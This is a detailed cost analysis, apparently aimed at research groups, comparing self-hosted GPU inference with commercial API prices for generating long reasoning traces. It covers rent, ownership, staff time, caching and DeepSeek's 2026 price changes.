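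An H200 server may be a better purchase because H200 rents have risen so much, but its price is uncertain. At $400,000, and with the same other costs, it would cost less than the $6.88 rent once use exceeded about 22%. Laurent's estimate for a single H200 runs from $30,000 to $55,000, and sellers may raise prices in response to higher rents. In China, where US export controls restrict supply, an H200 server cost 5.45 million yuan in September (nearly $780,000 at seven yuan to the dollar), according to SMM's *H200 SXM outright purchase price rises for three consecutive sessions*. A group should redo the calculation with a written quote and the lower rents it expects in later years.

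A university also has to check whether its machine room can power and cool the servers. Tom's Hardware reports that an eight-GPU A100 server draws at most 6.5 kilowatts and can be air-cooled, so it suits older rooms designed for about 20 kilowatts per rack. NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell racks draw 120 to 140 kilowatts and need liquid cooling. Smaller Blackwell servers exist, but any hardware that requires building work can cost far more than the $20,000 a year assumed here.

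### A workstation with one or two RTX cards

A workstation costs much less per hour, but its cards do less work in that time. Knoop and Holtmann put the price of an RTX 5090, a consumer card with 32 gigabytes of memory, at about $2,000 in January 2026. The rest of the machine might cost another $2,000. The example spreads the cost over two years, the lifespan they assume. It uses the same electricity price as before and no hosting fee, since the machine sits in an office.

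| | In use 20% of the time | In use 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One card, $4,000 machine | $1.29 per GPU-hour | $0.38 per GPU-hour |
| Two cards, $6,000 machine | $0.98 per GPU-hour | $0.30 per GPU-hour |

These figures assume the machine draws 0.8 kilowatts under load with one card and 1.4 with two. At the $0.27 per kilowatt-hour that Knoop and Holtmann give for the EU, the two-card machine at 80% use would cost $0.41 instead of $0.30. Card prices have probably risen since January, given the rise in rents.

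Two RTX 5090s can't hold Qwen3-32B at 16 bits. At 8 bits, the model leaves about 25 gigabytes free, enough to hold a 16-bit cache for five full olympiad traces. The workstation is therefore a cheap way to write and debug an experiment, and it can run a modest job on a small model over a few weeks. A group that needs the reference job's 850 million tokens within a week will still have to rent GPUs.

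### What the GPU price leaves out

Qwen3-32B takes 461 GPU-hours to complete the reference job at its measured speed on eight H200s. That comes to $2,489 at Nebius's rate of $5.40 per GPU-hour, but few groups would finish their first job for that amount.

**Loading.** At the 130 megabytes per second that Verma measured on one local disk, Qwen3-32B's weights take over eight minutes to load. If eight GPUs sit idle during that time, each restart uses 1.1 GPU-hours, or about $6. A restart of DeepSeek V4 Pro would use about 15 GPU-hours and cost $80. Downloading the weights takes more time, but a group can do it on a machine without GPUs before the GPU rental begins. At Nebius's October rates, such a machine with 16 processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory costs about $0.53 an hour.

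**Failed runs.** Runs usually fail because the prompt format is wrong, a length limit cuts off the traces, or the script saves its results only at the end. If the script saves each trace as soon as it is complete, a crash loses only the traces in progress. In the olympiad runs, about 156 traces were in progress at once across the eight GPUs. Losing all of them half-finished would waste roughly 1.4 million tokens, or six minutes of work. Saving this way also makes bulk trace generation a good fit for interruptible rental, where the provider charges less but can take the GPUs back at short notice.

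A slower provider can cost more overall despite a lower hourly price. In an example from tradingcenter.it, a provider that charges 10% less per hour costs 8% more in total if the job takes 120 hours instead of 100. Repeating a fifth of the work has the same effect.

Two eight-hour days of debugging use 16 GPU-hours on one card and 128 on eight. At $5.40 per GPU-hour, that costs $86 on one card and $691 on eight, so a group should debug on the smallest setup that runs the model.

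Leaving eight H200s idle for 14 hours overnight costs $605. Leaving them on from 6 p.m. Friday to 9 a.m. Monday costs $2,722, more than the whole reference job. A script that shuts the server down when the queue is empty can avoid these charges.

**Storage.** The text of 50,000 traces takes up only a few gigabytes, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's weights take up 865. At an assumed $0.10 per gigabyte per month, storing the weights would cost about $87 a month. Providers often charge for the disk even after the GPUs have stopped. Saving a model's internal activations costs far more. One layer of Qwen3-32B produces 5,120 numbers per token, so recording that layer for the whole job would take 8.7 terabytes at 16 bits and cost $870 a month.

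### Adding staff time

The whole cost of a self-hosted project is:

project cost = price per GPU-hour × (GPU-hours for the final run + GPU-hours for everything else) + storage + staff hours × hourly staff cost

Hourly staff cost should include benefits and overheads as well as salary. A group comparing self-hosting with an API should count only the extra hours self-hosting takes, because someone has to write prompts and check results either way.

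For the reference job, suppose that a researcher who costs $60 an hour spends 40 extra hours choosing a provider, setting up vLLM, running the pilot and watching the job:

| Item | GPU-hours | Cost at $5.40 |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | 461 | $2,489 |
| Repeated work (20%) | 92 | $498 |
| One idle night | 112 | $605 |
| Two days of debugging on one GPU | 16 | $86 |
| Twenty restarts | 22 | $121 |
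| Storage | – | $50 |
| 40 staff hours | – | $2,400 |
| Total | 703 | $6,249 |

The total is 2.5 times the cost of the final run, which raises the cost per million output tokens from $2.93 to $7.35. Staff time costs nearly as much as the final run. Cutting the GPU price by 20% would save $760, the same as using 13 fewer hours of the researcher's time.

A PhD student's hours may not appear in the project's budget, but the student could have spent that week on research. The 40 hours is an assumption, and a group new to GPU servers could easily need twice that.

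The formula for an owned server differs in two ways. It leaves out idle hours, because the server's cost per GPU-hour already includes them, and it adds the time someone spends on updates, user accounts and broken parts. Half a day a week comes to about 200 hours a year, or $12,000. That adds $0.21 per GPU-hour at 80% use and $0.86 at 20%.

Reusing the same setup for more jobs reduces the staff cost per job more than anything else. If the first job takes 40 hours to set up and each later one takes five, ten jobs take 85 hours in total, or $510 of staff time per job. The saving depends on keeping the same model, engine and provider, since changing any of them means redoing some of the setup.

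## What APIs charge for reasoning

A group's API bill depends on how many tokens of each kind it uses and on the seller's prices, which the seller can change at a few days' notice. The group doesn't pay for GPUs that sit idle overnight, for restarts, or for a week of a researcher's time on setup.

### The parts of a bill

Most APIs have three prices per million tokens. Uncached input is prompt text that the model has to process from scratch. Cached input is text at the start of a prompt that matches an earlier request, and it costs less. Output is everything the model generates, including the reasoning trace:

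request cost = uncached input × its price + cached input × its price + (trace + answer) × output price

Take a request to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, outside peak hours, with 10,000 input tokens (8,000 of them cached) and 5,000 output tokens:

| | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 8,000 | $0.003 | $0.00002 |
| Uncached input | 2,000 | $0.15 | $0.00030 |
| Output | 5,000 | $0.60 | $0.00300 |

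Output makes up a third of the tokens and 90% of the cost.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally return only a summary of a closed model's reasoning trace, or none of it, but bill for the full trace as output. OpenAI charges $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Outlook Business' *China’s AI Models Are Rewriting The Cost Of AI*. At that price, a 300-token answer would cost 0.6 cents by itself, but 10.6 cents with a hidden trace of 5,000 tokens.

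DeepSeek's V4 models reason by default, so a group that only wants answers has to turn reasoning off. The models can generate up to 384,000 tokens in one response. A reasoning trace of that length would cost $0.23 on V4.1 Flash off-peak and $1.52 on V4 Pro at peak.

Some sellers also charge more per token as the prompt gets longer. Outlook Business gives Alibaba Cloud's international prices for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a small coding model. Output costs $1.50 per million tokens when the input is up to 32,000 tokens, $2.50 up to 128,000 and $4 up to 256,000. Once an agent's history grows past 32,000 tokens, each output token therefore costs two-thirds more. Anthropic has charged more than its normal input price to write text to the cache, and a group recovers the extra charge only if it reuses the text.

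### Prices in late 2026

| Model | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Date of price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | 30 November |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | 30 November |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | 8 September |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | 8 September |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | $3 | – | $15 | 24 September |
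| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | 19 October |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | $4 | – | $20 | 24 September |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | $2 | – | $10 | 24 September |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | – | – | $25 | October |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | – | – | $50 | 13 August |

All prices are per million tokens. The V4 Pro prices come from DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page. They had not changed by 19 October, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a post by Yotta Labs, which sells access to the same models. The Luna price comes from the same post. The V4.1 Flash prices come from the *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* entry in the software company Merge's model catalogue. The Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Sonnet 5 prices come from Outlook Business. The Opus 5 price comes from Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*, and the Fable 5 price comes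 from Rai's *DeepSeek increases prices for AI services by multiple times* (2026).

Most of these figures are second-hand, and newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have come out since. A group should confirm any price on the seller's page before committing money. The table leaves out GLM, MiMo, Mistral Large 4 and Google's Gemini models, so a group should get those prices from the sellers' pages too.

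Open-weight models are not always cheaper than closed ones. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, costs 50% more than Sonnet 5, and Luna, a closed model, has the lowest output price in the table.

### Peak hours, batch discounts and request limits

DeepSeek doubles its prices for 35 of the week's 168 hours, from 01:00 to 04:00 and from 06:00 to 10:00 UTC, Monday to Friday. A job that ran evenly all week on V4.1 Flash would cost an average of about $0.73 per million output tokens.

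The peak falls during the Chinese working day, from 8 to 11 p.m. and from 1 to 5 a.m. US Eastern time in winter. An American group that queues its jobs overnight, as it would on its own server, would pay double for much of the night. It would pay less by running them during its own working day or at the weekend, when there are 63 consecutive off-peak hours.

Batch services give a discount to customers who can wait. The company runs the requests when it has spare capacity, usually within 24 hours. Doubleword, a host that mainly sells batch processing, offers the July version of DeepSeek V4 Flash at three speeds:

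| Service | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Real time | $0.09 | $0.18 |
| Asynchronous | $0.07 | $0.14 |
| Batch, within 24 hours | $0.05 | $0.09 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also sold batch processing at half price. Batches suit a study that collects one trace per prompt, because all the prompts are ready at the start. They are too slow for agents, which need the result of one call before making the next. Each batch can take up to a day, so an agent that makes 100 calls could take 100 days.

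APIs also limit how many requests a customer can run at once, which caps throughput. In September, DeepSeek's limit was 2,500 for V4 Flash and 500 for V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis measured V4.1 Flash at 214 output tokens per second on DeepSeek's API, according to Yotta Labs. If V4.1 Flash has the same limit as V4 Flash, 2,500 requests at that speed would produce a billion tokens in about half an hour. DeepSeek's servers may not sustain that rate for one customer. But even 500 requests at 20 tokens per second would produce 10,000 tokens per second, more than twice the 4,100 that eight H200s produced running Qwen3-32B on olympiad problems.

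Shortages of computing power are a more likely cause of delay. DeepSeek's status page recorded eight faults between the start of October and late November, mostly slow responses and occasional failed requests, according to 聯合新聞網's *一句「你好」值0.00258元 DeepSeek App可查token消耗帳單*. OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식* reports that DeepSeek capped free use of its chatbot from 16 November to serve paying API customers. Traffic to V4.1 Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many hosts, had quadrupled in two months. A script for a large job should therefore retry failed requests.

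### How DeepSeek's prices changed during 2026

DeepSeek began the year's changes with a cut. V4 Pro's output price was $3.48 per million tokens before a temporary 75% discount, which DeepSeek made permanent in May, according to Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model by 75* (2026). The company's *Models & Pricing* page for early June lists the reduced price of $0.87, and $0.28 for V4 Flash. These prices lasted until mid-August:

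| Output price per million tokens | Flash model | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 3 June | $0.28 | $0.87 |
| From 16 August, off-peak | $0.66 | $1.98 |
| From 16 August, peak | $1.32 | $3.96 |
| From 10 September, off-peak | $0.60 (V4.1 Flash) | $1.98 |
| From 10 September, peak | $1.20 (V4.1 Flash) | $3.96 |

In June, $1,000 bought about 3.6 billion output tokens from V4 Flash. In late August, it bought 1.5 billion off-peak or 760 million at peak. A grant budget written in June with a 50% margin for price rises would have been too small by late August, even if the group ran everything off-peak.

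The price of cached input rose faster on V4 Pro, from $0.0036 to $0.022 off-peak (about six times as much) and $0.044 at peak (about twelve times). Costs therefore rose more for agents, which reread a lot of cached text, than for single-prompt jobs.

DeepSeek gave some warning, but the early notices were a poor basis for a budget. On 30 June, *DeepSeek bucks China's AI price war with peak-hour surcharges for API services* (Jiang, 2026) reported that V4 Pro output would cost $1.77 at peak, about double the price at the time. On 6 August, the company told customers that a possibly substantial rise was coming soon (TechNode, *DeepSeek Plans Significant API Price Increases*, 2026). Rai reported the actual prices on 13 August, and the peak price was more than twice Jiang's figure. The new prices took effect at 16:00 UTC on 16 August (DeepSeek, 2026), so customers had about three days to finish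 their work at the old rates.

Paying DeepSeek in advance does not lock in a price. DeepSeek deducts each charge from a prepaid balance, but the balance is held in money rather than tokens, and it reserves the right to change its prices.

DeepSeek partly reversed its earlier price increase on 10 September, when it replaced V4 Flash with V4.1 Flash and sent requests for the old model to the new one (DeepSeek, 2026). Compared with V4 Flash's August prices, output became 9% cheaper, uncached input 32% cheaper and cached input 57% cheaper. The larger cut for cached input is consistent with the new model's smaller cache.

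DeepSeek also announced it would send V4 Pro requests to V4.1 Flash from 14 September. According to Yotta Labs, it cancelled the plan before that date and kept V4 Pro at its existing price. Had the plan gone ahead, a group using V4 Pro would have had four days to finish its experiment or accept a different model.

The V4.1 Flash prices then stayed the same through November. DeepSeek did not change them when it updated the model on 17 October, as Exame's *DeepSeek atualiza IA com promessa de respostas mais rápidas e menor custo* (2026) confirmed from the official table. In late November, 聯合新聞網 reported that DeepSeek's phone app showed peak rates of 2 yuan for input and 8 yuan for output. Those are double the off-peak rates of 1 and 4 yuan in TechNode's *DeepSeek formally launches V4.1 Flash, routes V4 Pro requests to Flash* (2026), so the September price list still applied.

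Eleven weeks of stable prices are only weak evidence that prices will hold for another eleven. DeepSeek said in August that its price rise was a way to allocate resources, and in November demand still exceeded its capacity. A group with a fixed budget can reduce the risk of a price rise by running its largest job soon after it gets a price, instead of spreading the work over a year.

### The same weights from different sellers

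Because V4.1 Flash is open-weight, a customer who dislikes DeepSeek's price can buy the model elsewhere. Merge's catalogue listed nine sellers on 30 November:

| Seller | Uncached input | Cached input | Output | Output at peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto | $0.105 | $0.0021 | $0.42 | $0.96 |
| DeepInfra (30% discount) | $0.14 | $0.0042 | $0.42 | $0.42 |
| Luminal | $0.135 | $0.0027 | $0.54 | $0.54 |
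| DeepSeek | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Particle AI | $0.15 | $0.003 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Fireworks AI | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 | $0.66 |
| Baseten | $0.30 | $0.03 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Novita AI | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Telnyx | $0.30 | $0.006 | $1.20 | $1.20 |

In June, AIBrix found that third-party hosts charged three to four times as much as developers for the same weights. In November, for V4.1 Flash, the cheapest hosts charged 30% less than DeepSeek's off-peak rate and the most expensive charged twice that rate. At peak, no host charged more than DeepSeek for output, though Baseten and Fireworks AI charged more for cached input. The advice to assume that the developer is cheapest is therefore out of date, at least for this model.

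A host's terms matter as much as its listed price. DeepInfra's output price returns to $0.60 when its discount ends. Particle AI charges double from 4 a.m. to 8:30 p.m. New York time, so an American group would pay the higher rate during the day, when DeepSeek charges its lower one. Telnyx limits responses to 64,000 tokens, while the other eight hosts allow 384,000. Hosts can also differ in how faithfully they run the weights.

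Prices for V4 Flash vary even more widely, although DeepSeek no longer sells it. In October, Yotta Labs charged $0.99 per million output tokens, eleven times Doubleword's batch price. Yotta's rate is exactly halfway between DeepSeek's old off-peak and peak prices, so it would have been cheaper only for customers who bought more than half their tokens at peak times. Alibaba may have charged even more. Under30CEO's *LLM API Pricing Climbs as Alibaba Lifts DeepSeek Rates* (2026) relays a price tracker's report that Alibaba raised its output price from $0.40 to $1.32. The figure needs checking because the tracker gave no effective date and Alibaba has not explained the change.

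Prices on OpenRouter can move from one day to the next. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026) recorded these changes in the listed output price of V4.1 Flash during one week in November:

| Date | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|
| 14 November | $0.60 | $0.50 |
| 16 November | $0.50 | $0.108 |
| 17 November | $0.108 | $0.50 |
| 19 November | $0.50 | $0.15 |
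| 20 November | $0.15 | $0.50 |

A job priced on 16 November would have cost more than four times as much the next day.

overfeed.news attributes such changes to DeepSeek, but this is probably a mistake. On 20 November, it recorded a rise in V4 Pro's output price from $4.44 to $9.50, when the last known price on DeepSeek's own API was $1.98 off-peak. An earlier change gives a better clue. On 1 November, the output price doubled from $1.98 to $4.00 while the input price fell by 83%, from $0.66 to $0.115. The starting prices match DeepSeek's own off-peak rates exactly, and a seller would be unlikely to make such opposite changes on one day. More likely, the listing switched from DeepSeek's price to another host's.

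The older April version of V4 Pro was just as unstable. Its listed price changed 47 times in 91 days, and its input price ranged from $0.21 to $1.60, according to overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026). The price of DeepSeek-R1's May 2025 version changed only four times over the same period and ended at $2.18 for output. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for the original R1 in January 2025, so R1 output is barely cheaper after nearly two years of progress in hardware and software. V4.1 Flash costs about a quarter as much off-peak.

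OpenRouter lets users choose a host by name and set a maximum price. A group that uses it should do both, because otherwise its next request may go to a host that charges several times as much as the last one.

### Cached input and the cost of an agent

An agent that works through a long task sends its history again with every call. It may therefore reread far more cached text than new text, as Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*, points out. Suppose an agent makes 100 requests that all begin with the same 500,000 tokens, such as a large code repository. Together they contain 50 million tokens of repeated input:

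| How the seller bills the repeated text | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, cached, off-peak | $0.003 | $0.15 |
| DeepSeek, cached, peak | $0.006 | $0.30 |
| Baseten, cached | $0.03 | $1.50 |
| DeepSeek, uncached, off-peak | $0.15 | $7.50 |
| DeepSeek, uncached, peak | $0.30 | $15.00 |

The cost of running the same model on the same text varies a hundredfold. Baseten and Novita charge the same for output, but Baseten charges five times as much for cached input. The two hosts therefore cost about the same for long reasoning traces, but Baseten costs much more for agents, which reuse a lot of cached input.

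The first request can't use the cache, so it costs $0.075 off-peak. The other 99 cost $0.0015 each, for a total of about $0.22. If each call writes 107 tokens, as in the coding-agent logs that Shi and colleagues used, all the output costs less than a cent. Cached input is then nearly two-thirds of the bill, not counting any new text the agent reads. DeepSeek likewise told customers that cache hits often account for a large share of agents' costs.

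A miss costs as much as 50 hits. If ten of the 100 requests miss the cache, the cost of the repeated text rises from $0.22 to about $0.89. Misses often come from small changes near the start of the prompt, such as a timestamp, a random identifier or a list of tools in a different order, because everything after the change counts as new text. A group can reduce misses by putting fixed material first and changing material last, and can detect them by checking the number of cached tokens that the API reports for each response.

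Switching hosts also causes a cache miss, because each host has its own cache. Moving an agent to a cheaper host halfway through would mean paying for all 500,000 tokens again. At DeepInfra, this would cost $0.07, nearly as much as cached input for the agent's remaining 50 requests would cost at DeepSeek. Caching matters little for a single-prompt job with a long trace, since nearly all the cost is output.

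### Cost per completed task

Besides writing traces of different lengths, models fail at different rates. If a group retries failures, and each attempt has the same chance of success, then on average:

cost per completed task = cost per attempt ÷ share of attempts that succeed

Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, put the cost of the October version of V4.1 Flash at about $0.20 per coding task. DeepSeek reports that this version solved 77% of tasks on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark. If the $0.20 figure comes from the same test, each solved task cost about $0.26.

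Global Times also claimed that comparable American models cost more than ten times as much per task. The gap in output prices is larger, at 33 times for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42 times for Claude Opus 5. Without exact per-task costs for the American models, we can't tell whether they used fewer tokens.

DeepSeek's figures are self-reported. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* describes a chart in which DeepSeek added its own results to DeepSWE's published costs. Artificial Analysis, which is independent of DeepSeek, also found the model's cost low. Among large open-weight models, only Xiaomi's MiMo V2.6-Pro had a lower cost per task.

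Cost per task can also fall while the price list stays the same. The October version of V4.1 Flash has the same price per token as the September one, and DeepSeek claims that it gives shorter responses. OhmyNews reports a larger change for Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, without giving a source: it used nearly 50% fewer tokens per attempt in an agent test and cost 58% less per task. Halving the tokens would save only 50%, so the average price per token must also have fallen by at least 16%.

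Differences in trace length can easily cancel out small price differences. GPT-6 Luna's output costs $0.50 per million tokens and V4.1 Flash's costs $0.60 off-peak, so Luna's output costs more overall if its traces are more than 20% longer. A larger price gap takes a bigger difference in length to offset. Kimi K3, for example, would have to write a third fewer tokens than Claude Sonnet 5 for their output to cost the same.

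The effort setting affects the cost too. In DeepSeek's chart, V4.1 Flash at low effort completed about as many tasks as some more expensive models at their highest setting. A comparison of two models should therefore state the setting for each.

A safety group usually wants traces rather than solved tasks, so it can replace successes with usable traces. In this invented example, the model with the higher price is the cheaper one:

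| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output price per million tokens | $0.60 | $1.20 |
| Mean trace | 20,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens |
| Cost per trace | $0.0120 | $0.0096 |
| Usable traces | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per usable trace | $0.020 | $0.011 |

A pilot on each model is enough to fill in such a table. The group should decide in advance what counts as a usable trace, for example a complete one with an answer in the right format. It should not discard traces merely because they lack the behaviour under study, since it needs them to estimate how often the behaviour occurs.

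## When self-hosting becomes cheaper

An API price sets a target speed for a group's own GPUs. Above that speed, a rented GPU produces tokens for less than the API charges. Setting the two costs equal and solving for throughput gives the break-even throughput:

break-even throughput = hourly cost of the setup × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × API price per million output tokens)

At Nebius's list price of $5.40 an hour, an H200 matches an API's price when it sustains 1,500 ÷ P output tokens per second, where P is the API's price in dollars per million output tokens and 1,500 is 5.40 × 1,000,000 ÷ 3,600. That is 2,500 tokens per second for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which costs $0.60 outside peak hours, and 100 for an API that charges $15.

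| API output price | Model sold at that price | One H200 | Eight H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.09 | V4 Flash, 24-hour batch | 16,667 | 133,333 |
| $0.42 | V4.1 Flash, cheapest hosts | 3,571 | 28,571 |
| $0.60 | V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek off-peak | 2,500 | 20,000 |
| $1.20 | V4.1 Flash, DeepSeek peak | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| $1.98 | V4 Pro, off-peak | 758 | 6,061 |
| $3.96 | V4 Pro, peak | 379 | 3,030 |
| $10 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 150 | 1,200 |
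| $15 | Kimi K3 | 100 | 800 |
| $20 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 75 | 600 |

The last two columns are in output tokens per second. They ignore API input charges, which hardly matter for long traces. The reference job's 25 million input tokens would cost $3.75 at DeepSeek, and including them would lower the threshold by less than 1%. For agents or long documents, a group should divide the whole API bill by the number of output tokens and use the result as the output price.

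### Measured speeds against the thresholds

In the olympiad test, Shi and colleagues generated 4,100 tokens per second with Qwen3-32B on eight H200s, or about 512 per GPU. At $5.40 per GPU-hour, that works out to $2.93 per million tokens, which is less than a third of the price of Sonnet 5 but nearly five times the off-peak price of V4.1 Flash. The four serving systems tested ranged from 3,092 to 4,592 tokens per second, so the cost stays between $2.61 and $3.88 whichever one is used. An optimistic estimate for a fuller batch, 8,800 tokens per second, lowers the cost to $1.36, which is still more than V4.1 Flash off-peak.

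For larger models, the closest thing to a long-trace test on a full node is in CloudRift's *Blackwell Dominates*. CloudRift, which rents out GPUs, ran GLM-4.6, an earlier mixture-of-experts model from Z.ai, with about 8,000 tokens in and 8,000 out per request. At Nebius's October prices, its results work out as follows:

| Node | Output tokens per second | Price per GPU-hour | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|
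| 8 × H100 | 2,834 | $4.50 | $3.53 |
| 8 × H200 | 5,588 | $5.40 | $2.15 |
| 8 × B200 | 8,037 | $8.50 | $2.35 |

A group that found H100s at the late-November market price of $2.95 would pay $2.31, so the three nodes can cost almost the same per token. All three cost far less than the closed models and far more than V4.1 Flash. The H200 node costs slightly more per token than V4 Pro off-peak.

CloudRift's own figure for the H200 node is $0.82 per million tokens, based on its estimate of what the hardware costs to own, which works out to about $2.06 per GPU-hour. The throughput figures probably count only output tokens, because if they included input, the implied ownership cost would be just $1.03 per GPU-hour, which is implausibly low.

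SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* lists a cost of $1.41 per million tokens for V4 Pro on B300s. That figure is based on the hardware costs of a very large cloud company and requests with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, so it is a poor guide to what a small group would pay for long traces.

V4.1 Flash on a group's own node is the most uncertain case. The node would need to generate 20,000 tokens per second to break even, with $510 of rent replacing a $510 API bill. It could reach that speed by running 1,000 traces at once at 20 tokens per second each, and the model's cache is small enough for eight H200s to hold them. DeepSeek's own servers averaged 14,800 tokens per second each in 2025 with R1, which uses more parameters per token, although DeepSeek spread that model over many more GPUs. The target therefore looks reachable, but it needs a test with long outputs.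 A pilot with an hour of loading and an hour of generation would cost about $90.

### The reference job at four prices

Qwen3-32B can do the job on one H200 if the group stores the model's weights in 8 bits. That leaves about 94 gigabytes of usable memory for the cache, as much per GPU as in the olympiad test, where each pair of GPUs shared one 16-bit copy of the model. If the single GPU also reaches 512 tokens per second, generating the 850 million output tokens would take 461 hours, or 19 days, and cost $2,489. Eight GPUs would finish in 58 hours for the same total rent.

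GLM-4.6 on eight H200s would take 42 hours and cost $1,825. The larger model probably looks cheaper than Qwen3-32B because slow requests at the end of the olympiad run lowered its throughput. With the fuller batch, Qwen3-32B would cost $1,159.

Buying the tokens from DeepSeek off-peak would cost $510 for output and $3.75 for input. GPT-5.6 Sol would cost $17,000 for output and $100 for input, and the group would see at most a summary of each trace.

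These are the costs of a clean final run. The next table adds the earlier allowances for a first self-hosted job, including repeating a fifth of the work and 40 extra staff hours at $60 each. The API rows also include repeated work, because failed runs cost money there too.

| Option | Final run | Repeated work | Idle time, debugging, restarts, storage | Extra staff time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
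| Qwen3-32B on one H200 | $2,489 | $498 | $227 | $2,400 | $5,614 |
| GLM-4.6 on eight H200s | $1,825 | $365 | $1,396 | $2,400 | $5,986 |
| V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek, off-peak | $514 | $103 | – | – | $617 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI | $17,100 | $3,420 | – | – | $20,520 |

Idle time and restarts are much more expensive with GLM-4.6 than with a model that runs on one GPU, because the group pays for eight idle GPUs. If GLM-4.6's weights take up 355 gigabytes, each restart from a slow disk costs about $33.

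A first self-hosted Qwen3-32B job breaks even at an API price of $5.50 per million tokens. This is the total cost of the job divided by the 1,020 million tokens, including repeats, that the group would buy from an API. For a group that runs ten similar jobs, staff time averages $510 per job and the break-even price falls to about $3.65. If staff time is free and nothing goes wrong, the break-even price is $2.93.

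Batch discounts can bring a closed model's cost into this range. Sonnet 5 would cost $10,260 at full price, including repeated work. If Anthropic's half-price batch rate still applies, that falls to $5,130, slightly less than the first self-hosted job.

The comparison between self-hosting and GPT-5.6 Sol is useful only if Qwen3-32B or GLM-4.6 can answer the research question.

### Changing one assumption at a time

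Starting from Qwen3-32B at $2.93, each row below changes one assumption, except that the last also uses a different card:

| Change | Self-hosted cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| None | $2.93 |
| GPU does useful work for 35% of the paid hours | $8.36 |
| GPU does useful work for 10% of the paid hours | $29.27 |
| H200 rent of $6.88 | $3.73 |
| Owned H200, in use 80% of the time | $1.09 |
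| Mean trace of 10,300 tokens | $2.40 |
| Mean output of 230 tokens (H100 at $4.50) | $0.56 |

The utilisation needed to break even is the self-hosting cost at full utilisation, $2.93, divided by the API price. It is about 15% against GPT-5.6 Sol, 29% against Sonnet 5 and 74% against V4 Pro at peak. Self-hosting costs more than V4.1 Flash even if the GPUs are never idle. A group renting by the hour can keep utilisation high by returning the GPUs when the queue is empty, so low utilisation is mainly a risk for long rentals and owned servers.

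**Rent.** To match $0.60 per million tokens at 512 tokens per second, an H200 would have to rent for $1.11 an hour. Spheron, another provider, lists it at $5.52, close to Nebius's price. Buying a server saves more than switching providers. A $400,000 server with eight H200s, used 80% of the time, costs about $2.01 per GPU-hour under the earlier assumptions about hosting and electricity. Its tokens would cost less than V4.1 Flash's peak price but more than its off-peak price.

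AMD cards are another way to lower the rent. Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026) found July prices of $4.71 an hour for the MI355X and $7.80 for the B200. It reports that the AMD card produced 1.42 to 2.15 times as many tokens per dollar on three models. On one of them, Kimi-K2.6, the AMD card was 14% slower than the B200, so its advantage came entirely from the lower rent. The tests ran on a cloud that specialises in AMD hardware, and a group would need to repeat them with long outputs.

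Free GPUs don't always make self-hosting cheaper either. Even without rent, 40 hours of staff time cost $2,400, nearly four times the $617 that V4.1 Flash's API would cost. Using borrowed GPUs is cheaper than using that API only if self-hosting takes fewer than about ten extra hours of staff time. A group that already has a working setup on a university cluster can easily stay under that limit.

A workstation comes closer to the cheap API than any rented server. With two RTX 5090s in use 80% of the time, the machine from the earlier example costs about $0.60 an hour, so it breaks even with V4.1 Flash off-peak at only 278 tokens per second. A rough estimate of its speed takes four steps:

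1. In 8 bits, Qwen3-32B leaves room for about 11 traces at half their final length.
2. Each decode step reads 32.8 gigabytes of weights and about 25 gigabytes of cache.
3. The two cards can read 3.6 terabytes per second together, using the figure that Knoop and Holtmann give for one card. That sets a ceiling of about 690 tokens per second.
4. The H200 pairs in the olympiad test ran at about 42% of their equivalent ceiling. The same share here gives 290 tokens per second.

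This is so close to 278 that only a pilot could show whether the actual speed is above or below it, and the slower connection between consumer cards might reduce the speed further. The reference job would take about 34 days. For a group that already owns the machine, the relevant cost is about $137 of electricity, well below DeepSeek's bill if setup takes no more than a few hours.

**Trace length.** The cost per million tokens falls by only 18% with traces of about 10,300 tokens, the length of the programming outputs. With replies of around 230 tokens, an H100 at $4.50 an hour produces tokens for $0.56 per million, just below V4.1 Flash's price.

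Short replies also reduce the API bill that self-hosting would avoid. Fifty thousand replies of 230 tokens contain 11.5 million output tokens, which would cost about $11 with V4.1 Flash, including input. Even GPT-5.6 Sol would cost only $330. A researcher's first day of setup would cost more than that, so self-hosting saves money on short replies only when a group needs millions of them.

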